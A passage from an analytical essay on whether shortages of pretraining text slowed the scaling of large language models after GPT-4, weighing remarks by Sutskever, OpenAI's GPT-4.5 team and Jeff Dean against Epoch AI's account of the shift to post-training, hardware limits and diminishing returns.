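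Sutskever's comparison is sound, although it isn't literally true, because people add text to the internet every day. Villalobos and colleagues assume that the indexed web grows by up to 10 percent a year, but training compute was growing about fourfold a year, which calls for twice as much text each year.

He was also talking mainly about the future. According to an article reproduced by Low (2024), he said that existing data could still take AI further, so he did not claim that a shortage had already prevented larger runs. He was not describing a training run he led either, because he had left OpenAI earlier that year and co-founded Safe Superintelligence.

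OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team spoke about this more directly in an April 2025 video discussion. One member said that up to GPT-4, OpenAI had mostly worked in a "compute-constrained environment". Starting with GPT-4.5, according to the excerpts Lockwood quotes, there were "some aspects of the data where we are much more data bound". Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of machine-generated notes on the video, contains a stronger version: "We're no longer compute constrained on the best models we can produce."

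The timing fits the calculation of how large a training run a given amount of text can support. Between 15 and 36 trillion tokens are enough for GPT-4, but a run with the compute estimated for GPT-4.5 would use roughly all of them in a single pass. OpenAI hasn't published how much text it had, so this may be a coincidence.

Given the words "some aspects", the shortage may have concerned only mathematics, code or expert writing. The team didn't specify which kinds of data were short, whether it had repeated any of them, or how much better the model would have been with more data.

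In the same discussion, a team member said the transformer, the design behind GPT models, makes spectacular use of data, but that there is a limit to how deep an insight it can gain from that data. The team said that people learn from far less, and expected research to bring a series of small improvements in data efficiency, "10% here, 20% there". Being "data bound" is therefore partly a limit of the algorithm, which a better algorithm could relieve without any new text.

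GPT-4.5's results show no obvious sign of a data shortage. Mark Chen, a senior research leader at OpenAI, told Big Technology that the model performed as he would expect given its additional compute and efficiency improvements. Chen had a product to promote, but tmychow extrapolated from earlier models and found that GPT-4.5 matched or beat the pretraining trend.

Even so, the results can't rule out a mild shortage. In the table of ways to spend 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, limiting the developer to 15 trillion distinct tokens raises the loss by 0.003 at most. That difference would hardly show up in benchmarks, and certainly not in an extrapolation from a few earlier models.

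According to an attendee's notes, published by gdymind, someone at the 2025 NeurIPS conference asked Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, whether developers were running out of pretraining data. Dean answered that he didn't quite buy it, because Google had used only a portion of its available video to train Gemini.

But video is a poor substitute for text. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that all the video on the internet holds about as much information as 1,350 trillion text tokens, but they use a generous conversion and doubt that video would change their forecast much. Dean's answer suggests that Google had more data to train on, but it doesn't show whether the company had enough good text.

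Dean gave a more useful answer when asked about medical data and languages other than English. He described pretraining as something like a zero-sum game, in which Google has to balance different kinds of data. If Google's models had been short of data overall, adding text in another language would have helped without a tradeoff. The tradeoff suggests that the limit was how many tokens Google could process, or how much the model could absorb. This account comes from an attendee's notes, not a transcript, so the exact wording may not be reliable.

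### Other reasons for slow growth

According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most of the best models from the two and a half years after GPT-4, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times its training compute. The largest training runs were growing about fivefold a year, but they didn't always produce the best models. Llama 4 Behemoth, for instance, used more than three times GPT-4's training compute without clearly outperforming its competitors.

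A shortage of text does not easily explain such a small increase. At a constant ratio of tokens to parameters, three times the compute requires only 1.7 times the text. If GPT-4 needed between 8 and 13 trillion tokens, its successors would have needed 14 to 22 trillion. Meta had about 14 trillion by early 2024, and any developer with a similar amount could have reached 22 trillion with a second pass over the data. Developers who wanted heavily overtrained flagships would have needed more text, but they could instead have trained a larger model and distilled it.

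Epoch AI's main explanation is a shift to post-training, the stage after pretraining that teaches a model to follow instructions or solve problems. Until 2024, developers typically used about a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, they found productive ways to use much more compute in post-training, mainly to make models reason at length. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these methods let a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute.

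The savings are large enough to explain a pause by themselves. In Epoch AI's illustration, the new methods would let a developer spending $2 million on post-training cut its pretraining spending from $200 million to $20 million and get the same performance. Such a developer would want to improve its post-training before paying for a larger pretraining run, even if it had unlimited text. The estimate comes from limited data, and the savings vary a lot between benchmarks, but they would have to be far smaller before the incentive disappeared.

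tmychow makes a similar case about the models of mid-2024, before the reasoning methods. GPT-4o and an updated Claude Sonnet were four to eight times smaller than GPT-4 but performed as well or better. tmychow credits techniques such as ending pretraining on higher-quality data and training on human preferences. These improvements did depend on data, but on small amounts of carefully chosen data rather than trillions more tokens.

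Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because post-training a very large model takes many experiments and a lot of specially designed data. OpenAI had little time for either because it was competing with Anthropic, whose models had been better at programming. This is an inference from outside OpenAI, but it explains why OpenAI followed a larger training run with a smaller one. A shortage of pretraining text would explain that much less well, because OpenAI had already had enough text for the larger run.

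Chips were also scarce, though most weren't being used for the largest models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. It estimates that GPT-4.5's final training run cost between $200 million and a little under $500 million, or 4 to 10 percent of that amount. OpenAI could probably have paid for a larger final run by giving up experiments, but it would have had to believe that the run was worth more than the research.

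OpenAI faced obstacles besides money. Lockwood's excerpts show that no single cluster had enough chips for GPT-4.5, so OpenAI had to spread the run over several and change its software to coordinate them. The team thought it had barely been able to keep up with its previous system. According to Deciphr AI's notes, the project took about two years from the first plans and occupied hundreds of people, and hardware failures were frequent early in the run. These problems are enough to make tenfold increases in compute slow, however much text is available.

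Several people also pointed to diminishing returns. Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* reports that Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, expected reasoning to define 2025 while returns to pretraining diminished. Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025) lists diminishing returns alongside enormous costs and a shrinking supply of good data.

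Returns can diminish even when text isn't scarce, however. With the refitted constants and unlimited fresh text, ten times the compute removes about a third of the loss that training can still reduce, and the next tenfold increase removes about a third of what remains. A developer could therefore stop scaling because a smaller improvement wasn't worth ten times the price, even with trillions of good tokens left.

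Text could still run short if pretraining runs started growing again. Epoch AI expected growth to resume once developers had exhausted the easy gains from post-training, but named a limited supply of high-quality pretraining data as one thing that could prevent it. A run with five times the compute of GPT-4.5 would use between 1 × 10²⁷ and 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. At 20 tokens per parameter, it would need 58 to 91 trillion tokens, about four to six times as many as Meta used for Llama 3 8B.
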